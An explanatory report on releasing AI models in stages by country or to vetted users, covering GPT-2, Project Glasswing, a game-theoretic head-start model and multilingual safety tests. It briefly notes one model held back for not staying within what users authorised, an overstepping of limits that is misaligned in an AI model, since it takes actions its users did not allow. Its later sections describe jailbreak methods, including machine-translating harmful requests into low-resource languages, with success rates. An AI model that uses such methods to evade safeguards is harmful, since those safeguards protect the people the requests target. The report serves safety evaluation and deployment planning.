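# Testing AI models in selected countries or with early users before global release

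## What staged geographic deployment is

Staged geographic deployment is the practice of opening a new AI model to users in one or a few countries, studying how people use and attack it there, and using the results to decide whether to open it elsewhere. It is a form of staged deployment, in which a developer gives access to a model in steps and makes a decision before each one. The developer writes down in advance what the results of one step must look like before the next can begin, and this condition is called a gate. A release that adds ten countries every Monday, whatever happened the week before, is only a slow launch, because the results don't affect whether it continues.

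At each step, a developer can limit who has access to the model, where they are, and which functions they can use. In an early-access stage, the developer admits people or organisations from anywhere, either by invitation or after checking who they are and what they want the model for. In a regional stage, access depends on the user's country or region. Developers usually enforce this through geofencing, which restricts a service by the user's apparent location, inferred from a network address, phone number or payment card. A developer can also open a model to everybody but leave out file uploads, voice, web browsing or the ability to run code. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of measures for general-purpose AI, describes a related limit, in which a model's provider holds its business customers to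 a fixed set of uses.

A developer can combine these limits. It could offer text chat to every adult in Portugal, image generation to two hundred invited artists there, and nothing to anyone else. The people or organisations with access during a stage form a cohort. There is a good case for changing one limit at a time between cohorts. If a developer adds a second country and turns on web browsing in the same week, and misuse then doubles, it will struggle to tell which change was responsible.

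The developer in this example wants to learn something about Brazil or Poland as well as Portugal. Carry-over is the degree to which a result from one country or cohort holds in another. Without it, the developer learns little about other countries from a regional test. Some countries lack a model because of laws, server shortages or government orders, and those gaps are not designed as tests.

### Attacks and safeguards

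Developers use a limited release in large part to learn about their safeguards, the measures that limit misuse. They build trained refusals into the model itself by rewarding it during training for declining certain requests, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that scores what the user typed or what the model is about to return and blocks it if the score is too high. In account review, which is slower, staff or software check customers' activity and close accounts that break the rules. Access rules determine who may open an account and how many requests each account may make.

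*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model from the system around it and treats safety measures as an attribute of the system. Its example is a chatbot whose developer adds external content moderation on top of the model. Testers attack the whole system, so if the developer replaces the content moderation before the next stage, part of what it learned in the previous stage no longer applies.

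A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should have prevented. An attacker might put a forbidden request inside a story, spread it over several messages or write it in code. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. Misuse doesn't always involve a jailbreak, since a fraudster can ask for a polite letter from a bank without getting around any safeguard. A jailbreak can also be harmless, as when a hobbyist gets the model to produce a forbidden swear word.

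Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its developer's permission, to find failures before real attackers do. The European Commission's (2025) code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a way to evaluate a model, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Red-teamers work to a brief and report what they find, whereas real attackers pick their own targets and keep successful methods to themselves. A developer therefore has reason to watch real attackers too, while it can still react. Watching them matters most when the model has a novel capability, meaning something that earlier released models could not do reliably. There is no record of how people misuse such a capability, because nobody outside the developer has had it.

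### Hosted models and published weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it produces. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and people send requests through a website, an app or an API, which lets other programs use the model. The developer can log the requests, add a classifier overnight, and cut off one account, one country or everyone.

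A developer can also publish the model's weights as a file for anyone to download. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that the developer then cannot decommission the model, and the same is true if someone steals or leaks the file. Solaiman (2023) adds in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that people with a downloaded copy can more easily weaken or disable its content filters. In her view, giving the file only to approved users does not solve the problem, since they can pass it on, but the approval process is still a useful barrier.

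A regional stage makes sense only for a hosted model, because once everybody in one country can download the weights, people in every other country will soon have them too. A developer that plans to publish its weights can still host the model first. In the sequence Gipiškis and colleagues describe, the developer opens the model through an API to trusted partners or the public, looks for dangerous features, and perhaps trains it further. It then publishes the weights if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. If publishing them turns out to be a mistake, no later stage can correct it.

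### From staging size to staging access

Companies released products in stages long before language models existed. In a beta test, a software maker gives an unfinished version to volunteers, who report faults. In a soft launch, common among makers of mobile games, a company sells a product in a few smaller markets and watches whether customers keep using it and pay for it before launching worldwide. Releasing an AI model in selected countries first is more like a soft launch than a beta test. But a soft launch is mostly about typical customers, while a test for misuse has to catch the rare user who means harm.

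The early case that shaped discussion of staged release in AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had built it in four sizes and feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the company published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (roughly the number of weights, the usual measure of a model's size), in February. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI could not take back a version once it had published the weights, but it could hold back the stronger ones.

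OpenAI wanted to use findings from each model size to decide what to do with the next. It also wanted to give researchers time to work on defences and the public time to become warier of what they read. Between releases, its staff monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found no direct misuse of GPT-2. Some people discussed misusing it, but they showed little technical understanding, and there was less of this discussion by mid-May. Four outside partners ran studies at the same time. Cornell University studied how readily people fall for generated disinformation, and its researchers reported that larger models brought diminishing gains in how convincing readers found the text. A centre at the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can detect the model's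 text after further training on a specialised subject.

This was real evidence, but it covered only part of the threat. Solaiman and colleagues concede that forum monitoring could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals, who do not plan in public. Staging by size also assumes that a small model's behavior indicates what a large one will do. That assumption fails for emergent capabilities, which, according to Gipiškis and colleagues, appear in larger models but not in smaller ones trained similarly. OpenAI also did not control when others built similar models. Students at two universities replicated GPT-2 during those months. One decided against publishing his version, while another group published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible.

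OpenAI also used a second kind of staging, in which the model stayed the same but only a small group could use it. While the public had only the small versions, OpenAI let its partners work with the larger ones under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface for generating text, or both. Later releases mostly followed this approach. Solaiman, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, placed generative systems announced between 2018 and 2022 on a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. She found that closing or limiting access to language models had become more common since GPT-2. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API. It first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 as a hosted service, then added an API seven months later.

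"Gradual or staged" differs from the rest of that list because it describes moving through the other levels. Developers can lose control during that process. Stability AI hosted its image model Stable Diffusion first and lost control of the weights twelve days later. The trend is also weaker evidence of caution than it looks. Solaiman notes that companies withhold parts of their systems to protect their competitive position and intellectual property as well as to prevent misuse, and hosted access serves all three purposes. Whatever their motive, hosted access gave developers the means to stage releases by user and by country.

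### The usual sequence

In October 2023, Partnership on AI, a body that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, published 22 guidelines in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). The guidance recommends that developers begin with staged releases and restricted access for frontier models, the most capable of their time, until they have shown that their safeguards are adequate. Partnership on AI consulted firms the guidance would apply to, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The expanded edition, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), recommends releasing frontier models in "limited, experimental environments" before full deployment, and describes this as an emerging and less-explored guardrail.

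Gipiškis and colleagues list "gradual or incremental monitored release" in their catalogue, which describes each measure but deliberately doesn't say when to use it. The European Commission gives staged access as an example of a safety mitigation, with vetted users first and wider access as monitoring allows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Commission's code is voluntary. These sources all define stages by environment, customer or vetted user rather than by country, so a developer that wants to test by country has to adapt their advice.

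Staged deployment usually begins with internal testing. Staff can examine versions of the model without safeguards, repeat experiments as often as they like, and fix faults before outside users encounter them. But they share the assumptions of the people who built the system, and their employer wants to release it.

Outside red-teamers are independent and know things the developer doesn't, such as virology or how fraud works in Lagos. Partnership on AI advises developers to choose red-teamers who have an incentive to find flaws, and to commission affected users as well as experts. The work is expensive. Gipiškis and colleagues estimate that one exercise may take several experts hundreds of hours. It produces a list of attacks that succeed, but it can't show how often people would try them, because every participant is there to attack.

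Testing with vetted partners shows how the model handles ordinary work. A hospital or a software company puts the model into its own products, gives it messy documents, and finds failures that red-teamers wouldn't think to provoke. But partners have signed agreements and could lose access if they misuse the model, so an absence of misuse among them is weak evidence about how unvetted users will behave.

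Strangers first use the model when it opens to invited members of the public or to a region. People who accept an invitation have usually shown some interest in the product already. A regional stage with open sign-up is less selective because anyone in the country can join, including people with bad intentions. The developer can then estimate for the first time what share of accounts attempts misuse, in which languages and by which methods, and whether its reviewers keep up. According to Gipiškis and colleagues, gradual release gives more time to find vulnerabilities and reduces the harm from those that exist. The reduction in harm is less certain when the stage is a country, because users there can still harm people elsewhere, for example by sending fraudulent emails.

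General release adds the remaining countries and languages, and enough users to reveal events too rare to show up in a small cohort. It also exposes the model to attackers who had no access to the earlier stages or no reason to target them. Developers have to keep monitoring the model and, if it is hosted, keep the option of pulling it back. Partnership on AI distinguishes three ways to do this: restricting the model to fewer uses, suspending all use while the developer repairs a fault, and retiring it permanently.

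## Deciding whether to stage a release and what it should find out

Since 2023, several developers have released new models or products first in a few countries or to people they had vetted.

| Launch | First users | Stated reason | Time to wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, 21 March 2023 | People on a waiting list in the US and UK | Feedback from more people | Seven weeks to over 180 countries and territories; 16 weeks to the EU |
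| OpenAI Operator, 23 January 2025 | ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US | Learning from users of a research preview | Four weeks to most countries with ChatGPT, but not the EU |
| OpenAI Sora 2 app, 30 September 2025 | Invited users in the US and Canada | Safety, and letting friends join together (for the invitations) | About four weeks to several countries in Asia |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | About 50 organisations | Securing critical software before attackers have similar models | Eight weeks to about 150 more organisations; no general release planned |
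| GPT-5.6, late June 2026 | Trusted partners | A request from the US government | "Coming weeks", according to the launch plan |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September 2026 | Vetted cyber defenders | Safer release, and a head start for defenders | 13 days to paying users worldwide |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November 2026 | Verified organisations | Fewer safeguards than the public version | Same day, as Claude Fable 5.2 with more safeguards |

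Google and OpenAI limited three of these seven launches by country, but they didn't say they had chosen any of the countries to find attacks there. Google wanted feedback on Bard, its first public chatbot, and began in two English-speaking countries. The EU waited longest for Bard because of regulation, after Ireland's data protection authority had asked Google for a privacy assessment. OpenAI said it wanted to learn from early users of Operator, an agent that could click and type on websites, but didn't explain why it limited the release to the US.

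The release of Sora 2, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, comes closest to a safety test. OpenAI listed limited invitations among its safety measures, and people misused the app within days. But OpenAI did not cite safety as a reason for starting in the US and Canada.

The reasons a company gives publicly for a staged release may be incomplete. It may start at home because its lawyers know the law, its moderators speak the language and its servers there have spare capacity. These are good reasons to start there, but they don't make the country a good place to look for attacks.

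The 2026 launches in the table all depended on vetting. In July, Google reserved an earlier security model for governments and trusted partners (Tolomia, 2026, *Google is launching three new AI models*). In November, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Some of the other limits came from governments. OpenAI limited the GPT-5.6 preview to select partners at the US government's request (IANS, 2026, *OpenAI limits new GPT-5.6 models for select partners over US govt request*), and a US export-control directive suspended all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

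### Four purposes and the users each one needs

A developer that wants to find misuse it hasn't thought of needs to let strangers use the model, which a regional stage with open sign-up does. A random sample of accounts, such as one in fifty worldwide, would do this too, and would cover more languages and kinds of attacker for the same number of users. A single country is the better choice when misuse spreads between people. Fraudsters copy scams that worked for someone they know, and people share jailbreaks in group chats. In a sparse worldwide sample, few of those people would have access at the same time. A developer can also prepare more thoroughly for one country, by hiring reviewers who speak the language and agreeing with banks and police on how to report what they see.

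Safeguards can fail by letting an attacker through or by blocking honest users. Invited red-teamers find the first kind of failure fastest, and a large group of ordinary users is the best way to find the second. To test the safeguards, either group needs a version that includes them. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google was still adjusting Argon's guardrails with feedback from early testers, but it planned to give its trusted cyber defenders a version without cyber guardrails. Defenders using that version could tell Google little about how well the guardrails worked.

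When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it would first launch new safeguards with a less dangerous model, an upcoming one in its Opus line, and refine them there. This is safer than testing them on the stronger model, although the most capable attackers may not bother attacking the weaker one.

Keeping a stage small limits the damage from misuse but makes unknown kinds of misuse harder to find. Suppose one account in 20,000 belongs to someone who will attempt serious harm. A country with two million accounts would contain about 100 such people, while an invited cohort of 200 would probably contain none. The larger stage will reveal more because it lets more attackers act, so its benefit depends on how quickly the developer reacts. Letting them act may be acceptable when the risk is spam or crude fraud. When the risk is help with a biological weapon, one success could be a catastrophe,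 so an open regional stage is a bad experiment and a vetted cohort is better.

To give defenders a head start, a developer needs to release the model first to an invited group. If it opened the model to a whole country, attackers there would get it on the same day as defenders, and could use it against hospitals and banks in countries where no defender had it yet. It still matters which countries the invited defenders come from, because a country whose software teams are left out will be less prepared when everyone gets the model.

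Each purpose also calls for a different gate. After a head start, the developer should ask how many serious flaws people have fixed. After a test of safeguards, it should ask how many attacks got through and how many honest requests the safeguards blocked. If fifty security teams use the model for a month and report no problems, the developer still won't know the answer to either question about safeguards. Google gave two purposes for Argon's first stage. Its product lead, Tulsee Doshi, told CNBC that starting this way gave the company more confidence and put the model in defenders' hands as soon as possible, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*.

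### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the fullest example of a head start so far. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, after finding that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes early finds, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also describes a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

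Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days. It had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

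Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May said that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, whether or not anyone had reported or fixed them. By the company's own count for the same day, it had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source software to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Finding flaws had become easy, and Anthropic now described checking, disclosing and patching them as the bottleneck.

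On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that they were based in more than 15 countries and that many worked in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements before it got access, but the announcement names no result that the first eight weeks had to produce before the project could expand.

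The later figures are much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 had so far been rated critical or high. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that only 33 organisations supplied the partner data, and that developers had released over 9,300 patches. That is roughly one patch for every 14 or 15 flaws.

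A separate count, based on Anthropic's own disclosure records, gives a worse result. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the records in November and counted 37,966 findings, of which 217 were labelled "fixed" and 1,654 were duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it isn't disinterested, and the records may miss fixes that nobody logged. But since September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

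The two counts are compatible because a large company that finds a flaw in its own code can assign engineers to it, whereas a volunteer maintainer who receives forty reports has to work out which ones are real. Glasswing clearly gave defenders knowledge of flaws before attackers had the same model. But users are protected only when someone writes a patch and they install it, and by both counts most of that work was still undone after seven months.

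On 6 October Anthropic made the project part of a broader programme with three tiers of access. Existing Glasswing members moved to the tier with the fewest restrictions, where Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each organisation.

### How long a head start should last

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, try to calculate the best length for a head start of this kind. They use a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and the other players respond as well as they can. The leader is an AI lab, and the other players are a defender and an attacker. The lab chooses a window, the number of weeks during which the defender has the new AI model while the attacker has only the previous one. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The lab can also withhold the new model from both for the whole game.

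The defender and the attacker then race over a few software flaws for 48 one-week rounds. In each round, each player attempts one step on one flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, a working method of attack. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Shipping always succeeds, and every other step succeeds with a fixed probability that depends on which AI model the player has. Once the patch ships, users install it at a steady pace, and all of them have it after nine weeks, a figure from average repair times in the software sector. The patch also helps the attacker, because comparing the old program with the new one shows where the flaw was.

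An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. A week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched costs the defender one unit of damage, and the cost falls as users install the patch. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last week to find each side's best play, then choose the window that gives the lab the highest payoff:

*lab's payoff = defender's welfare − (weekly cost of delay × weeks the attacker waits)*

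The defender's welfare is the expected damage counted as a negative number, less a small charge for every step the defender takes.

Nobody can observe the success probabilities directly, so Landolt and colleagues prompted GPT-5.1 to estimate weekly success rates from benchmark results in the role of five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. For Mythos Preview, the estimates averaged 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it.

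A step with a weekly success rate of 0.31 takes 1/0.31 weeks on average, or a little over three. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks to get a working exploit for a single flaw, and the defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. If the attacker has only Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier Anthropic model in the comparison, the success rates for the attacker's two steps are 0.22 and 0.14. The attacker then needs almost 12 weeks, so the defender is ahead on average.

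With two flaws, the best window is 24 rounds, or 168 days. It lowers the attack frequency by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27, compared with releasing to everyone at once. When the attacker and defender both move from GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare barely changes.

The 168-day window depends heavily on the model's assumptions. With one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks, half as long, probably because the defender takes one step a week and a second flaw roughly doubles the work. Neither figure applies to Glasswing's partners. The model allows at most three flaws and a single defender, while they had many thousands of flaws and many teams working in parallel.

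The loss from delay matters just as much. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on it, so they tried different values and chose 0.05 units a week, which is in the range where the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. At that value, the loss over 24 weeks is 1.2 units, and the window improves the defender's welfare by 3.48. A lab that loses more each week would choose a shorter window.

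The finding that some head start is best is more robust than the estimate of how long it should be. Landolt and colleagues drew the success rates at random around the estimates, 150 times for each of four steps from one model to the next, and a head start was best in 80 to 95 per cent of the draws. This is only partly reassuring, because all five experts were GPT-5.1, and random draws around their average won't reveal any mistake they share.

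Landolt and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't get an equally good model elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and 168 days is about five and a half months. If a rival released one sooner without safeguards, the head start would end for everyone. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to later work, and say their calculation supports a strategy, not a precise duration.

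The lab in this model also learns nothing, because it knows every success rate before it starts. The results therefore apply only to the head start and can't justify staging as a way to find misuse or test safeguards.

Google widened access to Argon after 13 days, which looks very short beside 24 weeks. In the model, a defender with Mythos Preview would on average still be looking for the first flaw after 13 days. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the wider release on 13 October, though free users were still waiting, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Two weeks may be enough to adjust guardrails, but it is very little time to secure software. That matters less if Argon gave attackers little that they didn't already have.

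### When the new model is only slightly better

A serious objection to staging in general is that if a new model can do hardly more than models already on sale, there is little new misuse to find, and holding it back protects nobody. The objection is stronger if the developer has tested the model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, hardened it against jailbreaks and set up good monitoring, because a limited release would then repeat work already done.

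Landolt and colleagues' own results partly support the objection. The case for a head start was weakest for the smallest step in their comparison, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, where attacks fell by 14 per cent. In a fifth of the draws, a head start wasn't the best choice.

Mythos Preview was a larger step, at least in cybersecurity. Landolt and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-stage network intrusion from start to finish. They also cite Mozilla, which used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. In October Anthropic made a stronger claim about another unreleased model, saying it had built working exploits for Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari,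 Android, Windows i Linux* notes that nobody outside the company is known to have repeated the tests.

Other releases of 2026 were smaller advances. By Google's own figures, Argon scored 77.9 per cent on a test of long software tasks, against about 74 for its closest rivals, and tied for first place at fixing security flaws. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2 per cent more flaws than Opus 5.5 in an internal test. These results make the case for a long head start much weaker for Argon or Mythos 5.2 than it was for Mythos Preview. However, a model that is only a little better on average can still be much better at one dangerous task.

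The objection also depends on good safeguards. Anthropic said in June 2026 that releasing Mythos-level capabilities generally would require highly robust protection against cyber misuse, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built. However, testing before release can catch some faults without a regional stage. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised, and released a successor in November.

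So the objection fails for Mythos Preview but more or less holds for many routine upgrades. For such upgrades, a developer might release the model to everyone and withhold only fine-tuning, further training on a customer's own data. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, is harder to withhold because customers usually write their own.

### What waiting costs

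A limited release makes most people wait to use the model. The delay is an inconvenience if the model is just a slightly better chatbot, but if it finds security flaws, the delay can leave a hospital running vulnerable software for longer. While Argon was available only to a few, the security company Wiz used it to find a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals around the world, which earlier frontier models had missed. The limited release gave Wiz early access but kept the model from other security teams that might have found similar flaws.

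A staged release can leave out a very large number of defenders. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most a few for every thousand who needed access. Landolt and colleagues' model does not account for the defenders left out, because it has a single defender who represents them all and always gets the new AI model first. A small software firm in Nairobi that is outside the programme, for example, waits as long as the attackers do, and benefits from the head start only if somebody inside the programme fixes the software it depends on.

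Waiting also becomes less useful over time. Early in a stage, each week may reveal new kinds of attack or lead to important patches. Later, the findings tend to repeat, and rivals catch up. Before each extension, a developer can multiply the chance that another week will reveal something that changes the release by the harm this would prevent, then compare the result with what people still waiting would lose in that week. The inputs will be guesses, but a developer that can't name any finding that would change its plans has no reason to extend the stage.

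For a head start, the comparison depends on how quickly flaws are patched. If maintainers fix only a handful a month and thousands are waiting, more weeks of exclusive searching mostly add to the backlog. Money and staff for maintainers would probably help more than extra time. Anthropic said in June that it wanted to shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them, but the records VulnCheck examined five months later suggest that the shift had not gone far.

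### Testing before publishing weights

A delay of some months is easier to justify before a developer publishes a model's weights, because publication can't be undone. During the hosted stage, the developer also has to work out what people will do with the model once they can remove its safeguards, which is a harder question.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI limited misuse of DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, filtered sexual content from the training data, commissioned outside red-teaming, blocked explicit prompts and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got some sexual images out of the model, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no one successfully using it at scale to make intimate images of particular people.

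Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, after running a beta test and adding a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images. Anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off, and the beta test reportedly included no red-teaming for intimate images made without consent. People soon used versions of the model to make such images.

Stable Diffusion's training data also contained a substantial amount of sexual material, including images of child abuse, so the difference in access alone can't explain the contrast between the two. But a longer beta test of the same kind would not have helped Stability AI much, because its testers were using the model without modifying it.

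People's modifications to the model were a large part of the problem. In September 2022, a month after the release, a tool called DreamBooth let users train an image model to depict a particular person from three to five photographs. Early abuse had mostly targeted celebrities, but with DreamBooth and similar tools, a few pictures from a social media account were enough to target someone.

To test a model usefully before publishing its weights, a developer would give some trusted testers access to the weights on machines it controls. The testers would switch off the filters, train the model further on the kind of material an abuser would use, and combine it with tools already in circulation. They should do the same with the best model that anyone can already download, because only the difference between the two results would be a consequence of publishing.

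A hosted regional stage can provide evidence of demand for harmful content, which these testers can't. If a noticeable share of users in the first country ask for nude pictures of classmates and the classifier refuses them all, the hosted product has done well. But those requests also show how people may misuse the downloadable version, since its users can remove any classifier. The gate for a hosted release can therefore be based on the attacks that got through, while the gate for published weights should also include the blocked attempts, and the developer should assume that many of them will succeed.

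## How attacks and attackers differ between languages and countries

A model that looked safe in one country can fail in another, where the languages, the attackers and people's ideas of what is harmful may all differ.

### Why safety training may not reach every language

A language model learns most of its abilities from enormous amounts of text, but it learns to refuse harmful requests from a much smaller set of examples, most of them in English. The text may teach it enough Zulu to understand a request for help with a bomb, even if its safety training included no such request in Zulu. Researchers call this mismatched generalisation, because the model's abilities extend to a language that its safety training did not cover. The problem is worst in low-resource languages, which have little written text to train on.

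The best-known demonstration is from Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English requests into 12 other languages, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the answers back. Human judges decided whether each answer engaged with the request. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1 per cent of the requests in English, but with 53 per cent in Zulu and 43 per cent in Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could try Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in turn would have succeeded with 79 per cent of the requests, compared with 11 per cent for Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi.

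GPT-4's poor command of some languages slightly protected it against attacks in them. About two-thirds of its answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because it produced nonsense, misread the request or only translated it into English. This protection weakens as models get better at a language, unless their safety training in that language improves at the same pace.

An attacker can use machine translation to attack a model in Zulu without knowing the language. Google charged two US cents to translate 1,000 characters. A model available only in Britain is therefore already exposed to attacks in Zulu, so its developer can't put off testing in Zulu until the South African launch.

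Yong and colleagues could not see inside GPT-4 to find out why the attack worked. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) offers an explanation based on the internal workings of models. A model represents text as a long list of numbers, which you can picture as a point in space. Some directions in that space are associated with refusal, and a model tends to refuse a request that lies far enough along them. Ifebi and colleagues found that the refusal mechanism still works in low-resource languages, but harmful requests often don't lie far enough along these directions to trigger it.

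One study tested 18 languages, sorted into four tiers by resources, and found that safety changed sharply between the second and third tiers in every model. It also tested transliteration (writing a language in another script) and code-switching (mixing languages), and each produced its own pattern of failures. Many people write this way every day, for example by typing Hindi in Latin letters, so a test that uses only clean translations will miss some of the ways a country's users write.

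### What newer tests found

Later tests still find a gap between languages, but its size depends heavily on the model and on how hard the testers try. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, on 75 harmful requests. The model gave no unsafe answers in English. When the same requests were machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe answers in 375 attempts (9.3 per cent), with between five and eight in each language.

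The English score may understate the model's failure rate, because a model that fails 4 per cent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of handling 75 requests without a failure. A small classifier did all the labelling in this test, and its accuracy may vary by language.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) reports much higher jailbreak success rates in commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski spread their attacks over several messages in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Automated attacks succeeded 59.8 per cent of the time on average, and human red-teamers succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time. The red-teamers did 20 per cent better than the software in Afrikaans but only 1 per cent better in Kiswahili. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation had weakened the automated attacks. A developer that relies on machine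 translation will therefore tend to underestimate fluent attackers, and by more in some languages than in others.

The way testers score answers can also hide failures. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study of 12 Indic languages in which some prompts required the model to answer in a fixed data format. The requirement increased refusals but didn't prevent jailbreaks, so a developer that counted only refusals would have overestimated its model's safety.

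Classifiers can be weaker in some languages too. *A Translational Note* cites a 2026 finding that filters designed mainly for English became much less accurate when prompts were fully adapted to African languages. If a developer adds a classifier to make up for weak refusals in Yoruba, both may fail on the same requests.

### Joint tests by national institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. These institutes have formed an international network, which published joint testing exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines each institute's part in the exercises, lists none after July 2025.

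Singapore led the multilingual exercise, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes tested two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, but some languages had only part of the set. Native speakers checked the translations, and people at each institute judged whether the answers were acceptable.

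On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. The share tended to be slightly lower in other languages than in English, but it stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English figure. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Japanese and Korean have plenty of written text, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

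On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, with one model about 8 per cent behind its best other language and the other 14 per cent behind. A developer that treats its English results as the best case could miss such a fault.

Marking answers in ten languages is expensive, so developers often use another language model as the judge. The institutes compared such a judge with their human markers. The two disagreed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. In the most common type of disagreement, the tested model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information, and the judge had accepted the answer. If a judge is more lenient in Japanese than in French, the model will look safer in Japan than it is.

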